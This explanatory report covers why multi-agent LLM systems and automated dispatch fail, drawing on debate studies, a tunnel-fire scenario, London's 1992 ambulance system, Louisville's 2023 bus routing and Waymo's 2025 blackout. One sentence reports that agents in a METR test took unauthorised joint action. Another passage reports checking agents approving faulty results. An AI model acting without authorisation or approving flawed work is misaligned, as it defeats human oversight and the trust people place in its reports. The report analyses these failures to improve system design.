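Some developers hope that agents working on the same question will correct each other. In a typical debate, every agent answers, reads the other answers and may then change its own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 of these tasks for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), using questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to gpt-oss (120 billion). Almost half the tasks ended in a wrong answer, and the team analysed the 3,211 of these that had gone beyond one round.

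Reasoning errors were equally common in these failed debates and in 500 successful ones, at 35 percent. But the agents kept to a wrong reading of the question in 60 percent of failed debates and 8 percent of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones. In 94.9 percent of the failed debates, the agents did not recover from an earlier error or uncertainty. This figure is less informative than the comparison, because a debate that contains a mistake and ends wrongly has, almost by definition, not recovered.

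When agents debated a question, the answer most of them held after the first round usually won, whether or not it was right. When most agents started with a wrong answer, the group corrected itself about a third of the time. A minority with the right answer changed the result in 6 percent of debates and lost in 13.5 percent. Results depended heavily on the subject, and groups did much better on medical questions. The agents also became more confident as the debate went on, even when they were wrong, so their confidence is a poor reason to skip a human check.

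Teams of seven agents failed about as often as teams of three. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a correct minority. Letting agents look up documents cut failures from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require several facts. Pitre and colleagues also found that teams built on one model were worse at recovering from errors than teams that combined different models, possibly because copies of a model miss the same errors.

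Agreement between agents can also lead them to act without authorisation. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that large groups of agents took unauthorised joint action during a test that year.

### When several agents beat one

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends strongly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teams scored up to 80.8 percent higher than a single agent on financial questions that divide into separate parts, but up to 70 percent lower on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

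In a control room, several agents could probably collect road closures, passenger numbers and crew positions at the same time without interfering with each other. Deciding the order in which ten buses should leave a blocked street is more like the planning tasks, so a single agent, or better an optimiser, seems safer. In the same paper, teams helped less when a single agent already performed well. Single agents have improved since 2025, so the case for a team may be weaker now.

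Many of the reported gains from teams of agents may come from extra information, since a team often makes more searches and reads more text than the single agent in the comparison. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to remove this difference by giving one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same tools and the same type of instructions in five arrangements. The model forecast the outcomes of 100 real events in each arrangement. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant. With only 100 questions, though, they could have missed a moderate difference.

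Other reviews have similar findings. Ishfaq and Melo cite studies in which sampling several answers from one agent and choosing the best often matched a team at the same cost. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on the limits of agents and concluded that the work of coordinating agents often cancels out the benefit. Only two of those papers were mainly about coordination between agents, so this conclusion rests on a small part of the material they reviewed.

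### How errors add up along a chain

A pipeline of agents is less reliable than any of its steps. Suppose an agent transcribes an emergency call, another writes the incident report, and a third drafts the response, much as in Leidos' C2AI. If each is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.913

or about 91 percent. Nine incidents in 100 would contain an error somewhere. With ten such steps, only 74 percent would be free of errors.

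Real errors are not independent. A caller shouting over an alarm may cause errors at every step. When errors are concentrated in the same few calls, a larger share of calls is handled correctly from start to finish. With three steps, that share could be as high as 97 percent. But the higher share is little reassurance if the difficult calls are also the most urgent.

Some mistakes don't matter, and a later agent can sometimes correct one, for example by noticing that a street isn't in the city. Plausible-sounding errors are more likely to go uncorrected. In the puzzle experiments, once an agent had invented a fact, the agents could not correct the answer later in the conversation.

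Adding a checking agent at the end may help, depending on what it can read. If it compares the plan with a faulty transcript, the two will match and the plan will look right, which puts the agent in the same position as C2AI's commander.

The following example uses invented rates to show the difference between a checker with the transcript and one with the original recording. The transcript is wrong in 10 percent of incidents, the two later steps are still right 97 percent of the time, and the checker catches 80 percent of the errors it has the evidence to detect.

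| Errors per 1,000 incidents | From the transcript | From later steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 53 | 153 |
| Checker reads the transcript | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| Checker hears the recording | 20 | 11 | 31 |

The checker that reads the transcript removes most of the later errors but none of the original ones, so the total falls by little more than a quarter. It could make matters worse if staff take its approval to mean that someone has checked the address. The 80 percent figure for the checker with the recording is optimistic if that checker uses the same speech recogniser, which may get the same word wrong again.

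Tests of real checking agents are not very encouraging either. According to Cemri and colleagues, a reviewer might check that a chess program compiles without checking that it follows the rules of chess. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies their catalogue of failures to newer models and finds that wrong approvals distinguish failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved a faulty result in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 94 and 50 percent.

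Checking is still worthwhile, since *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that errors spread further in teams with no central check. But a checker needs evidence that the other agents did not produce, such as the call recording, a second caller, a camera image or the city's list of streets. The debates support this, since access to documents reduced failures and extra agents did not.

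### Two good plans for one street after a tunnel fire

Accidents can also happen when every agent does its job correctly. Suppose smoke fills a metro tunnel near Harbour station at 17:40. The metro operator's transit agent plans replacement buses to the next station, Mill Road. The ambulance service's dispatch agent plans how ambulances will reach the station and take patients to hospital. The agencies keep separate records, and their agents can only exchange messages.

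Canal Street leads from Harbour station towards both Mill Road and the hospital. It is a one-way street with a single lane.

| Time | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 17:42 | Transit agent to dispatch agent | Smoke at Harbour, trains stopped, about 600 passengers leaving through the station |
| 17:44 | Dispatch agent to ambulance crews | Wait on the station forecourt, take patients to hospital by Canal Street |
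| 17:45 | Dispatch agent to transit agent | Ambulances on their way, forecourt must stay clear |
| 17:46 | Transit agent to dispatch agent | Forecourt will stay clear, replacement buses to Mill Road start at 17:55 |
| 17:47 | Dispatch agent to transit agent | No objection |
| 17:48 | Transit agent to bus drivers | Load at the stop on Canal Street, continue to Mill Road |

A dispatcher saw a sensible ambulance route and approved it before it went to the crews, and a transit controller saw a sensible bus plan and approved it before it went to the drivers.

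If a bus holds 75 people, moving 600 passengers takes eight buses. They arrive two minutes apart from 17:55 and each takes four minutes to load, so at least one bus will be standing in the only lane until 18:13. An ambulance that turns into Canal Street just behind a bus could wait four minutes with a patient on board.

The transit agent was never told that the ambulances needed Canal Street, though this was in the dispatch agent's records and on the crews' screens from 17:44. No message was false, but the transit agent's message at 17:46 didn't name the street, so the dispatch agent had nothing to compare with its own route. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) explains that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed, so checking each component separately is not enough.

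Three of the four problems from the puzzle experiments appear here. Neither agent asked which streets the other needed, nobody listed the streets in both plans, and the dispatch agent accepted the bus plan without checking it against the ambulance route. Better models might do better, but the agents in the experiments were told that each held part of the puzzle, whereas neither agent here has any sign that something is missing.

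Separate ownership adds to the difficulty. The agents that Cemri and colleagues studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so a central agent could in principle have seen both routes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes other failures that arise only when agents have different owners or private information.

A shared rule could have caught the conflict at 17:46, nine minutes before the first bus. Both agencies would have to reserve streets near an incident in a common list before sending vehicles, and ordinary code would refuse any reservation that overlaps with another:

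- ambulances: Station Road, Canal Street, Hospital Road
- buses: Canal Street, Mill Road
- in both plans: Canal Street

The transit agent would then have to find another street or refer the conflict to a person. The comparison needs no language model, and it works even if neither agent asks a question.

A person could have caught the conflict at 17:47, when the dispatch agent answered "no objection" on its own. If the transit agent's message had named Canal Street and the dispatcher had answered it, they would probably have remembered approving an ambulance route along that street three minutes earlier. The transit controller was less able to catch the conflict because the ambulance route wasn't on their screen. Requiring another approval from the controller would have taken time without showing them the route.

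The shared list also has weaknesses. Both agencies must use the same names or numbers for streets. Someone has to release Canal Street after the last patient has left, or the buses will keep taking a detour all evening. A list of vehicle routes would also leave out the 600 passengers walking across Canal Street to reach their bus. Ambulances should probably have priority by default, but the agencies would need to agree beforehand on who can make exceptions.

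## Two automated systems that failed at launch: London ambulances in 1992 and Louisville school buses in 2023

In London's ambulance dispatch system in 1992 and Louisville's school-bus plan in 2023, software took over work that dispatchers or schedulers had done. Both services broke down on the first full day, and outside investigators examined why. Neither system used generative AI or multiple agents, but unlike the puzzle experiments, both cases show what happens in a working service once the data is wrong.

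### What the London system was supposed to do

In 1992 the London Ambulance Service covered about 6.8 million residents and handled between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day, mostly using paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicates and passed the form to one of three allocators, each responsible for a part of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher phoned its station or radioed the crew. The process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

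South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes the computer-aided dispatch system that was to replace the forms. Tracking equipment would report where each ambulance was, and crews would press buttons to report whether they were free. The software would then propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal and send it immediately. In simple cases, the whole process might take less than a minute. Only harder cases would go to an allocator. A person would still approve each dispatch, but usually not a specialist in allocating ambulances, as before.

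No other British emergency service had automated this much. The London service had abandoned an earlier computer system in 1990, after spending about £7.5 million, because it failed its load tests. For its replacement, managers set a deadline 11 months after they advertised for suppliers, although consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made product. The winning bid was about £700,000 cheaper than the next. It included only £35,000 for the dispatch software, from a small company that had never built a system of this kind.

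The software wasn't ready by the 8 January 1992 deadline, so the service introduced it in stages. By autumn, call-takers were entering calls on the computer, but allocators still had printed copies and could override the software's proposals.

### How bad data overwhelmed the control room

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the service switched to the full system. Managers removed the paper records, merged the three divisions into one, separated the allocators from the radio operators and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. The software was the same as in the weeks before, but staff could no longer easily correct it.

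It needed nearly perfect data and didn't get it. Radio signals failed in some parts of the city, and the channels jammed when crews logged on at the start of a shift. Crews dealing with a patient sometimes forgot to press a button. Others took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. In the morning, with few calls, staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, the errors began to feed on each other:

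1. The software lost track of ambulances, so it sent one that was too far away or sent several to the same patient.
2. Fewer ambulances appeared to be free. The remaining ones were further away, and the software took longer to calculate proposals for them.
3. When reports from a vehicle didn't fit the expected sequence, the software produced an exception message for a person to sort out. It also put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list.
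4. Staff couldn't clear the messages fast enough. Uncleared messages generated more messages, the long queues slowed the computers, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen.
5. Patients waited, so people rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, and the average time before someone answered peaked at about 10 minutes.
6. Crews who arrived late met angry relatives. Some grew frustrated and pressed the buttons in the wrong order or took another vehicle, which made the data worse.

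Most of the extra work on the two days came from the failure itself, although managers suggested that the days had been unusually busy. The inquiry team found that ambulances carried fewer patients than on an average October day. After adjusting for repeat calls, it put the number of calls only 6 percent above average.

At one point someone cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computers, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. An instruction to keep voice radio to a minimum helped more automatic messages get through, but it also kept crews and control staff from correcting wrong assignments by talking to each other.

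A simple model shows why such a queue can get out of control suddenly. Suppose staff can clear *c* messages an hour, new problems add *a*, and every message still waiting produces *g* more. With *b* messages in the queue, its length changes each hour by

*a* + *g* × *b* − *c*

The queue shrinks if *b* is below (*c* − *a*)/*g* and grows if *b* is above it. With invented values of *a* = 50, *c* = 60 and *g* = 0.2, the tipping point is 50 messages. A queue of 40 falls to 38 in an hour, while a queue of 60 grows to 62 and then grows faster each hour. If slow computers reduce *c* to 55, the tipping point falls to 25, and a queue of 40 also grows.

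Once the queue passes that point, normal demand is enough to keep it growing. The control room then needs more staff or a different way of working. The people who assist driverless cars can face a similar overload, as happened with a robotaxi fleet during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

### The return to manual working and the crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to its semi-manual method. Call-takers still used the computer, but it printed each incident, and staff contacted the nearest station to find an ambulance. Managers also put more call-takers on each shift. This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week.

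Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed down and then froze. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance went out, until none was left. A standby server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up only for the paperless version of the system, and nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff replayed the call recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, then worked entirely on paper. Few people were calling at that hour, so there was little disruption.

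An ordinary programming error caused the crash, and better checking of code changes might have prevented it. The October failure is more worrying because, according to the inquiry team, the computer largely did what its designers had intended, but the design depended on data that London's crews and radios could not supply.

### Claims about deaths and the blame on crews

Press reports said the October breakdown might have led to 20 deaths, and the health workers' union NUPE said it had "directly led to patients dying". But the inquiry for South West Thames Regional Health Authority found that coroners' courts had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them.

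That finding is limited because most of the period it covers came before the new system started, and the inquiry team did not try to estimate how many patients the delays had harmed. The figure of 20 deaths is unproven, but nobody showed that the delays were harmless.

Managers repeatedly blamed wilful misuse of the system by ambulance crews. The Independent reports that David Blunkett, Labour's health spokesman, accused a minister of telling MPs five days before the computer crashed that the problems were "behavioural rather than technical". The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of misuse and thought any such misuse would have been one cause among many. When the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, presented the inquiry's report to Parliament, she spoke of "failures on all sides" (Hansard, 1993).

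### Fewer buses and more start times in Louisville

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, had about 93,000 pupils in 2023 and too few bus drivers. It hired the routing company AlphaRoute to find a plan that needed fewer drivers. Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, an audit of what followed, draws on 101 interviews, school visits and GPS records. According to WHAS11, a local television station, the school board asked for the audit voluntarily and the district paid $224,913 for it.

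A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. The district had used two main start times. AlphaRoute's algorithm searched for the combination of start times and routes that needed the fewest buses within limits set by the district. The final plan had main start times of 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, plus six others for smaller groups of schools. The district had run 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's July 2023 plan needed 567 buses.

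This left less room for delays. Drivers who had mostly made two runs each morning now usually made three, so a delay on the first could make a bus late for two more schools. Prismatic Services also found that the six extra start times achieved very little. Only 17 buses used them to make four or five runs in a morning.

The district introduced a new school-choice plan on the same day. The plan let families in West Louisville choose a school closer to home, but most current pupils stayed at their old schools, so buses had to serve two sets of school boundaries at once. Staff estimated that this alone would have required another 100 routes. The district had planned to try new start times at a few schools in August 2022, but instead changed everything together a year later.

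### The assumptions that failed

AlphaRoute asked the district to fill in a form about its buses. The district guessed some of the numbers and put question marks after them. AlphaRoute then noted different values beside these guesses, and almost all of the new values made it easier to find a plan with fewer buses.

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
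| Extra time for each pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time at a school before the next run | "Probably 5-10 minutes" | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |

On a run with 12 stops and 48 pupils, stopping and boarding would take 12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, by the district's guesses, and 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's values. If the final routes used AlphaRoute's values and the district's guesses were right, a bus with three such runs would be half an hour behind schedule by its last school.

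The GPS records from the first day fit this pattern. Of the arrivals they captured, 45 percent were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74 percent at those starting at 8:40 and 82 percent at those starting at 9:40. The records don't show how much of the delay the stop times caused, since many other things went wrong, and some of the recorded delays may be false.

The plan also used the wrong measure of demand. The district apparently gave AlphaRoute a list of all pupils entitled to a bus, without estimating how many would ride. It counted actual riders only once a year, and one leader told the auditors that it relied on "gut feeling". AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the district had fixed the start times. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which has slightly more eligible pupils and a larger area, studied who rode and now uses 519 buses and three start times. This comparison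 suggests that the missing data mattered, though one district doesn't prove that Louisville could have done the same.

Drivers had trouble following the plan. Their route sheets grew from about 12 pages to more than 30, but lacked directions from the garage to the first stop and from a school to the start of the next run. Some sheets included instructions to turn a bus around in the middle of a street. Between 80 and 90 percent of routes differed between morning and afternoon, so drivers couldn't learn the morning route and reverse it in the afternoon.

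The plan mostly left out two schools and gave no stop to about 1,500 pupils who had stayed at their old school. It also treated some daycare centres as home addresses, and on the first day a bus dropped 40 children half a mile from their daycare centre.

### The first day of school

The final routes arrived on about 17 July, 23 days before term began on 9 August. That day, 68 percent of the recorded morning arrivals came after the bell. In the afternoon, 16 percent came more than 45 minutes after school had ended. Some pupils got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS cancels school due to transportation issues* (2023) reported that the district first announced a two-day closure to fix the problems.

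AlphaRoute said that the district had added 5,000 stops after receiving the plan. The total rose from 33,363 stops to 38,389, an increase of 15 percent (13 percent in the audit). On some of the affected routes, nobody had updated the travel times or adjusted the later trips by the same buses.

Prismatic Services replied that staff had to add many of these stops because AlphaRoute had left children out. Its estimates for the different kinds of correction add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the whole increase. But the categories may overlap, and neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say how many stops they had added for each reason, which makes the match weaker evidence for Prismatic's explanation.

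The two accounts are compatible, because staff had to add stops for children whom the plan had missed, and the added stops made the timetable wrong. Coordinators made these changes largely by hand, using Google Maps or similar apps to estimate the extra minutes. If a child needed both a morning and an afternoon stop, the coordinator could add one but often had no easy way to find out which garage handled the other.

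The argument about responsibility continued after the audit came out in March 2024. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that some findings were untrue and disputed the delivery date of 17 July. An AlphaRoute representative had told the auditors that the routes were only meant to be "about 80% complete" by that date. The company later sent the school board a 16-page response (Louisville Public Media, *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, 2024).

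The district accepted more of the blame. Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports that Superintendent Marty Pollio and his staff agreed with nearly all the recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them. Pollio also called some of the conclusions inaccurate, according to WHAS11's *I think we have improved*.

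### Testing, training, data and a way back

| | London | Louisville |
|---|---|---|
| Load testing | No test of the complete system under full load | A forecast of late buses at more than 70 schools, with no change of date |
| Staff training | Often months too early, with crews and control staff apart | One session on the routing software, about a month before term |
| Data quality | Wrong or missing vehicle positions and status reports | No reliable ridership data, and pupils without stops |
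| Way back | A semi-manual method that staff had used until the day before | No old plan that still fitted |

London's managers did not know how the system would behave on a full day, although they had been warned. An internal review in March 1992 concluded that testing the communications at high volume was essential, but the service's board never received the report. The chief executive instead wrote that there was no evidence the finished software would be unreliable. The inquiry team objected that a system on which lives depend needs positive evidence that it works.

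Louisville's leaders had better information. Several days before school started, they had a report listing more than 70 schools where buses would probably be 20 to 30 minutes late. By then parents had their children's start times and the district had too few drivers for a simpler plan, so it may have seemed too late to stop the launch.

In both places, the people who knew the work best had little chance to find mistakes early. Ambulance crews had little say in the design of London's system. Louisville largely excluded its transportation department from planning, partly because some staff thought the department's specialists lacked experience or wouldn't be objective. When the garage coordinators saw the routes in mid-July, they quickly found serious problems and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them.

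The two services differed most in how easily they could recover. London could restore its previous method in a day and a half because the staff, printers and radio procedures were still there. Louisville could not easily return to its old routes, which were designed for different start times and school boundaries and needed more drivers than the district had. AlphaRoute sent staff to help, but the start times stayed the same. In a survey that winter, 76 percent of principals said transport was worse than the year before. The following spring, the district proposed ending bus service for 14,000 pupils, and the board postponed the vote after reading the audit, WDRB reports.

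## A robotaxi fleet in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, sent far more requests for help than usual to remote assistants, the employees who advise the cars from a distance. Some cars stood in junctions while they waited for an answer, and a few got in the way of ambulance and fire crews. London's ambulance control room had a similar problem in 1992, when it broke down as staff could no longer clear the messages that the computer produced.

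The case matters for transit and dispatch because many automated cars needed the same few people at once, during an emergency. A dispatcher who has to approve agents' proposals could also face many simultaneous requests. The cars are not language-model agents, but the problem did not depend on how well software handles language.

### From a substation fire to a backlog of requests

The outage began with a fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company. The times below come from PG&E, via Smart Cities Dive, and from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services.

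| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already out |
| 1:09 p.m. | PG&E's large outage begins |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to the remote assistants climb far above normal |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling its cars |
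| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can safely cross, and the car waits for an answer, which comes quickly on most days. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published in the days after the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the method worked most of the time.

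Waymo's account doesn't explain why the surge came four hours after the outage began. Dusk and Saturday-evening traffic may have contributed. The company did not stop the service as soon as the requests piled up. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Cars therefore kept driving towards more dark signals for most of an hour. After the suspension, some presumably still had to pass a few more to reach a depot.

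Waymo's explanation is more convincing than the one in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, which is that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. This may have happened in places, but if most cars had lost contact, Waymo could hardly have received an unusual number of requests from them.

### Three blocked emergency crews and 31 phone calls

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Robotaxis were also in the path of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA doesn't report how the delays affected patients or the fires.

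Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. GSMinfo, a technology site summarizing a Fast Company investigation of city records, reports a total of almost three hours. If so, the other 30 calls averaged about four minutes. Even four minutes is a long time for a dispatcher in a blackout, when 911 calls had risen by 40 percent.

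Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests that had delayed answers to the cars. Calls from people reporting stalled cars were therefore competing with requests from the cars themselves. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and, according to Carroll, reached them almost immediately. A city can't rely on this, because its mayor may be busy or may not have the right phone number.

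Police and firefighters moved some cars themselves. Waymo knows of two such cases, but Carroll said responders had to move many of the stalled vehicles and had become "a default roadside assistance". Neither the city nor Waymo thinks emergency crews should have to do this.

### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

SFCTA says that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, gives the same figure. Other sources report the number of stops rather than vehicles. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026), which summarises an earlier Fast Company article, gives nearly 1,600 "stoppage incidents". *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, a figure that city officials took from Waymo's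 data.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops there, or about 1.9 per car. SFCTA and Local News Matters apparently mistook a count of stops for a count of cars. No more than 829 cars can have stalled, and the number may have been much lower if some stalled repeatedly.

The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. Not all of the 1,593 events were blocked junctions. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic human drivers, and argues that nobody can tell whether a car needed the help without reviewing each stop by hand. Both objections are reasonable, but the count also leaves out every stop shorter than two minutes.

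The total time the cars stood still would be a more useful measure. The definition implies that it was at least 1,593 × 2 = 3,186 minutes, or about 53 hours. It could be several times higher, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car. This fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals, as 63 is 4.0 percent of the 1,593 stops. CBS News describes the 63 as cars stuck in junctions, but the number stuck there was probably lower, because Waymo's retrievals include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

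At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo withheld the number of stops as confidential, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later, but said that this did not waive its claim to keep similar data confidential in future.

### How many requests 70 assistants can answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer particular questions, and the driving software can accept or reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. The 70 include a specialist team, based only in the US, that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of crashes, so fewer than 70 are free for ordinary requests.

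The share of the assistants' time that requests take up is their utilisation:

utilisation = *N* × *r* × *h* / *s*

*N* is the number of cars, *r* is the number of requests each car sends per minute, *h* is the number of minutes an assistant needs for each request, and *s* is the number of assistants. Nobody outside the companies knows *r*. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-vehicle companies he questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. The following figures therefore assume a value for *r*. They also assume that each request takes 30 seconds.

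If each car sends one request every 30 minutes, the fleet sends 100 a minute, and utilisation is

3,000 × (1/30) × 0.5 / 70 ≈ 0.71

or 71 percent. This is comfortable as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry in one city and a confusing detour in another. The number of requests in a minute then varies around 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of the average. The assistants can answer 140 a minute, four standard deviations above the average, so they would rarely fall behind and would catch up quickly if they did.

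In a blackout, the requests share a cause, so they arrive together. Spare capacity that is ample for unrelated problems gives little protection against such a correlated failure. If each car sends a request every 15 minutes instead, the fleet sends 200 a minute. The assistants still answer only 140, so 60 go unanswered each minute.

The backlog would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. Once 900 cars are standing still, the remaining 2,100 send only 140 requests a minute, which the assistants can barely handle. But by then nearly a third of the fleet is stationary, and each car waits more than six minutes for its answer.

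Only part of the fleet was in the blackout, so San Francisco's cars must have sent requests much more often than cars elsewhere. Suppose that all 829 San Francisco cars were in the dark area at once and that the other 2,171 each sent one request every 30 minutes. The cars elsewhere would use about 72 of the 140 answers available each minute, leaving 68 for San Francisco. A backlog would begin once each car there sent more than about one request every 12 minutes. A car that met one dark signal a minute would reach that rate by sending a request at only one signal in 12. This estimate is rough because the fleet was somewhat smaller in December, but it shows how requests that the software sends only occasionally can overwhelm the staff.

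### Waymo's changes and the case for managing the fleet as one system

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and has since adapted them to a larger one. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. This makes sense, because a power outage affects a whole district and the assistants shouldn't have to deal with it separately for every car. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. At the hearing, the company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

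Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, had suggested days after the outage that poor management of requests might be part of the explanation. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, and argues that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent. For example, if three cars stand in a line, answering the last car's request first doesn't help because that car can't move until the first one does. It may even have to send another request later, which adds to the backlog. Smith offered this as speculation, but Waymo's changes go some way in the direction he proposed.

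More staff would be of limited help. If all 829 cars had sent a request every two minutes, San Francisco alone would have needed about 207 assistants, three times as many as Waymo has on duty worldwide. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, also think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could damage roads and mobile networks along with the traffic lights. If the networks failed, cars might not receive a blackout marker.

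Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, draws almost the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. The 7,000 successful crossings give his view some support, as does a case Markey's office cites, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. But the software sends these requests when it is uncertain, and a car that crosses without sending one can cause a crash, which is worse than a traffic jam. Waymo says its cars will now cross dark junctions "more decisively", but its announcements include no figures on how this affects crash risk.

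How a car behaves when nobody answers its request for help matters more than either side of this argument suggests. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry whose request goes unanswered should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This is a design requirement rather than a test result, and stopping safely is easier on a motorway with a hard shoulder than at a crowded city junction. Still, the requirement limits the harm from overloaded staff. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may not deserve to count as level 4, the category for vehicles that can reach a safe state without human help.

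Markey's office reports that some companies' vehicles, including Waymo's, often pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, but Waymo's filing describes cars that stayed at junctions. This may be because the software pulled cars over when they lost their connection, but not when they were connected and waiting in a long queue for an assistant. An agency buying any system that waits for human approval should ask about both cases.

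Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its cars completed every ride that day without interruption. Those cars had driver-assistance software and a person at the wheel who could look at a junction and drive through. The comparison shows the advantage of having one overseer per vehicle, but it is weak evidence of whose software is better.

### Later incidents and the rules of 2026

A second large jam followed on 4 July 2026. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a park by the bridge, and some ran out of power and needed a tow (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). The mayor raised the problem with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). The shared cause this time was congestion. The blackout marker addresses only one of many possible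 causes of correlated failure in a fleet.

Waymo seems to have managed a flood better, although a storm can be forecast and a substation fire cannot. It reduced its Bay Area fleet before heavy rain on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at around 11 a.m. that day. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes two cars in trouble, one of which blocked a flooded junction.

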